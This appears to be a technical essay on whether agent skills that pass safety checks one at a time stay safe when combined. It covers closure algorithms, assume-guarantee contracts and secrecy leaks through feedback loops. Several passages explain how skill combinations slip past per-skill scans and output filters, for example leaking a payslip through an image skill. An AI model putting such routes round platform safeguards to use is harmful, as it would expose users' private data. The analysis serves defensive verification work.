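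The theorem is compatible with the induction proof. In the proof's terms, the agent's current capabilities are its state, and loading a skill is a step. Loading $A$ is safe when the agent has nothing else, but not when it already has $B$. The induction requires every step to be safe from every state in the shared set, so the skill that supplies $A$ fails the condition. An ordinary scan misses this because it examines the skill as if nothing else were installed. Spera's conclusion that checks on individual components can never guarantee the safety of the whole is true of such scans, but not of a check against a shared safe set. A skill that loads $A$ only when $B$ is absent would pass that check and be safe to combine.

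Spera's model assumes that all the rules and forbidden capabilities have been listed, and that an agent never loses a capability. A follow-up paper, *Safety as Computation* (2026), calls the second of these the Monotonicity Assumption. Some good protections violate it by taking capabilities away. For instance, a platform could cut off network access for the rest of a session once the agent opens a private file. The agent then never has a private file and a connection at the same time, but the pair of skills still counts as unsafe in the model.

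### How common are joint dependencies?

Spera examined 900 tasks from two public collections, 500 from ToolBench G3 and 400 from TaskBench, to estimate how often rules with several premises matter in practice. A task counted if at least one step needed two or more capabilities together. In Spera's example, a travel agent can book a flight only when it has both a price and a visa check. Of the 900 tasks, 383 had such a step (42.6%, 95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

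Spera counted dependencies, including harmless ones such as those involved in booking a flight. The figure suggests that the single-premise proof will rarely cover a whole skill library, but it doesn't measure how often combined skills are dangerous.

The count is also uncertain. TaskBench comes with labelled dependencies, but in ToolBench a program inferred them. Two people labelled a tenth of those tasks by hand and agreed well (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Spera points out that the program could still have made systematic errors. The paper lists two more collections that could settle this, but their results are pending.

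### Checking every combination

Testing all combinations quickly becomes impossible. In the scan of skills from ClawHub, 651 skills passed on their own. If a test took one second, testing every combination of them would take this long:

| Size of combination | Number of combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 skills | 211,575 | 2.4 days |
| 3 skills | 45,770,725 | 530 days |
| 4 skills | 7,414,857,450 | 235 years |

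Testing every pair of skills isn't enough, because three skills can be unsafe together even if each pair is safe. Suppose a platform blocks private text from leaving but doesn't inspect pictures. One skill reads payslips, another turns text into pictures and a third publishes pictures. The agent needs all three to leak a payslip, so every pair passes.

The number of hidden dangers also grows with the number of premises. *Safety as Computation* shows that a harmful rule with $k$ premises creates at least $2^{k-1}-1$ pairs of sets that are unsafe together. This number comes from dividing the premises between two agents. Each premise can go to either agent, which gives $2^k$ divisions. Two of these leave one agent with nothing, and the rest come in mirror-image pairs, so there are $(2^k-2)/2 = 2^{k-1}-1$ different ones. If the harm needs all $k$ premises, each agent is safe alone in every one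 of these divisions. There are 3 such divisions with three premises and 511 with ten.

If somebody has already written down the rules, checking takes much less work. Removing capabilities never enlarges the closure, so every subset of a safe set is safe. A user with ten skills therefore needs to calculate only the closure of everything the ten skills provide, instead of testing 45 pairs and 120 triples. Spera's algorithm computes this closure in time proportional to the total size of the rules.

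A platform might also want to list the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if the agent loses any one capability. Spera claims that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. That can't be right unless all those problems have fast methods, because checking a set of $k$ capabilities takes at most $k+1$ closure calculations, one for the whole set and one for each version with a capability left out. Listing all the minimal sets is hard because there can be so many. If a harm needs 20 ingredients and there are two ways to get each, there are more than a million minimal sets.

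A closure calculation is only as good as its list of rules, and in practice the main obstacle is finding those rules. Agent skills are mostly plain text, and the ClawHub scan showed that a program infers capabilities from such text unreliably.

### Working parts and failed systems

Engineers met this problem long before there were AI agents. Leveson describes how the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed while trying to land. Its legs produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which the engineers knew was normal. The software treated these signals as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but nobody had considered how they would interact.

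Leveson concludes that "safety is a system property, not a component property". The induction proof partly supports this, though it also shows that engineers can check the parts one by one once a shared safe set exists. Checking the lander's software against a set that required the engines to stay on until touchdown would have exposed the fault. But choosing that set takes knowledge of the whole system, including what the legs do during descent.

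Designers can also reduce the number of interactions they have to understand. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately separated its parts. They divided the airspace into sectors, strictly limited how controllers hand over aircraft between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. In the capability model, separation removes rules with several premises, so engineers can learn more about the whole by checking individual parts.

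### Contracts between parts

Computer scientists manage the remaining interactions systematically with assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract with an assumption $E$ about its surroundings and a guarantee $M$ about its own behaviour. The stopping skill, for example, could assume that the robot reaches the doorway at no more than 2 metres per second, and guarantee that it stops before the stairs. If the corridor skill guarantees that speed, an engineer can verify each skill separately and still be sure that the sequence stops the robot before the stairs. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) sets out the general problem of proving a guarantee for a whole system from contracts like these.

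Contracts can also depend on each other. *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* gives an example with two processes, one that changes a number $a$ and one that changes a number $b$. The first process changes $a$ in two steps and can go wrong if $b$ changes in between. It therefore assumes that $b$ stays fixed while $a > b$, and the second process assumes that $a$ stays fixed while $b > a$. Both assumptions hold because neither process changes the smaller number.

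Such reasoning looks circular, and it is circular if the contracts are written carelessly. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each must keep to the right if the other does. If the contract is only "$E$ implies $M$", one robot can swerve first and still satisfy it if the other swerves later, because the assumption $E$ is then false for the run as a whole. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, fix this by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. If both robots have kept right up to step $t$, both must keep right at step $t+1$, so neither can be the first to swerve. This is the same induction as for the shared safe set.

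If all 651 skills follow one set of contracts, engineers need 651 checks instead of 211,575 tests of pairs, and each new skill adds one more check. In *Composition*, Lamport calls splitting up proofs "a way to make proofs harder", and for a system that never changes, a direct proof of the whole may well be simpler. But engineers keep adding skills to a library, and without contracts they would have to redo that proof each time.

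### Why secrets are different

The contracts in Abadi and Lamport's work cover rules that an inspector can check on a single run. If a robot must not fall down the stairs, a recording of it falling proves that it broke the rule. An inspector can't check secrecy this way, because whether a run leaks information depends on which other runs could have happened. An observer learns something about a secret if what he sees would have been impossible, or less likely, with a different secret.

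McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, shows that Abadi and Lamport's method does not cover many security properties, because these depend on the whole set of possible runs. A system in which every run is possible reveals nothing about its secret input. If a designer removes every run except those in which the secret input reappears as public output, the system reveals the whole secret, even though each remaining run was possible before.

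McLean examined several definitions of secrecy and three ways to connect two systems. If both systems satisfy one of these definitions, the combined system also satisfies it when they run side by side or when one passes its output to the other. Some of the definitions can fail when the receiving system also sends output back.

In McLean's example, two systems process secret requests. When a public user sends a command to cancel, a system with no request in progress answers "nothing to cancel" half the time. A system running alone, if it works fast enough, is always idle when the command arrives, so its answer reveals nothing about the secret requests. When the two systems are connected in a loop, requests pass back and forth between them. If a spy on the secret side sends nothing, both systems answer "nothing to cancel" a quarter of the time. If the spy floods the loop with requests, one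 of the systems is always busy, so they never both give that answer. McLean calculates a leak of about 0.17 bits per symbol, which means the spy needs about six rounds to pass on one bit.

Language-model agents often create loops of this kind, because they read one skill's output, pass it to another and use the result to choose the next step. Proving separately that each of two skills keeps a secret may therefore not prove that an agent using both will keep it. McLean recommends avoiding feedback where possible. Separability, a strict property, survives feedback, but it requires that the public and secret sides cannot affect each other. An agent would have to handle private files in a session completely cut off from the outside, which rules out many useful tasks.

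### What contracts cost when skills are learned

Contracts can rule out safe behaviour as well as unsafe behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) earns the most. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. A contract that requires the second agent to choose 0 lets the first choose 1, so the team can earn the most, but it also forbids (0, 1), which is safe. Skills that run at the same time, such as separate skills for a robot's arms and legs, can have the same problem.

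Adalat and colleagues give each agent its own rule. Before training, their method verifies that the rules together imply the team's safety rule and that no agent ever runs out of permitted actions. During training, the agents try different verified contracts and learn which one earns the most reward, so they stay safe while they experiment.

This approach requires a finite model that captures everything relevant to safety, which is hard to build for a robot with cameras and many joints. It also requires searching for suitable contracts. With 100 candidate rules for each of five agents, there are 10 billion possible contracts, so Adalat and colleagues limit how many they examine. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) had already identified the main challenge of assume-guarantee reasoning as automatically finding a small enough assumption.

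When no exact model exists, engineers can settle for a weaker guarantee. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each part trains with a rough model of the other and prepares for the worst behaviour the model allows. The aim is for both parts to meet their specifications with at least a chosen probability. A rougher model is easier to build, but it includes bad behaviour that the real part would never show, so the part training with it becomes more cautious than necessary.

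Probabilities also make contracts easier to misread. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, measures the probability that a run satisfies "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", so runs in which the assumption fails count as successes. Suppose the stopping skill works 90% of the time when the robot arrives slowly enough, but the robot arrives too fast in half of all runs and then always falls. The stopping skill satisfies its contract in 95% of runs, even though the robot falls down the stairs in 55%. The excessive speed shows up only in the corridor skill's contract, which fails half the time. Even when every contract is reliable, rare failures can add up, as they do in a sequence of skills.

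A proof about a skill covers only the version that the engineers verified. If training then changes the skill, they have to verify it again, unless an external filter enforces the contract.

For agent skills, a platform can enforce this by cutting off the network once a session has opened a private file. The induction then holds for every combination of skills and any model, as long as the platform controls every route by which data can leave.
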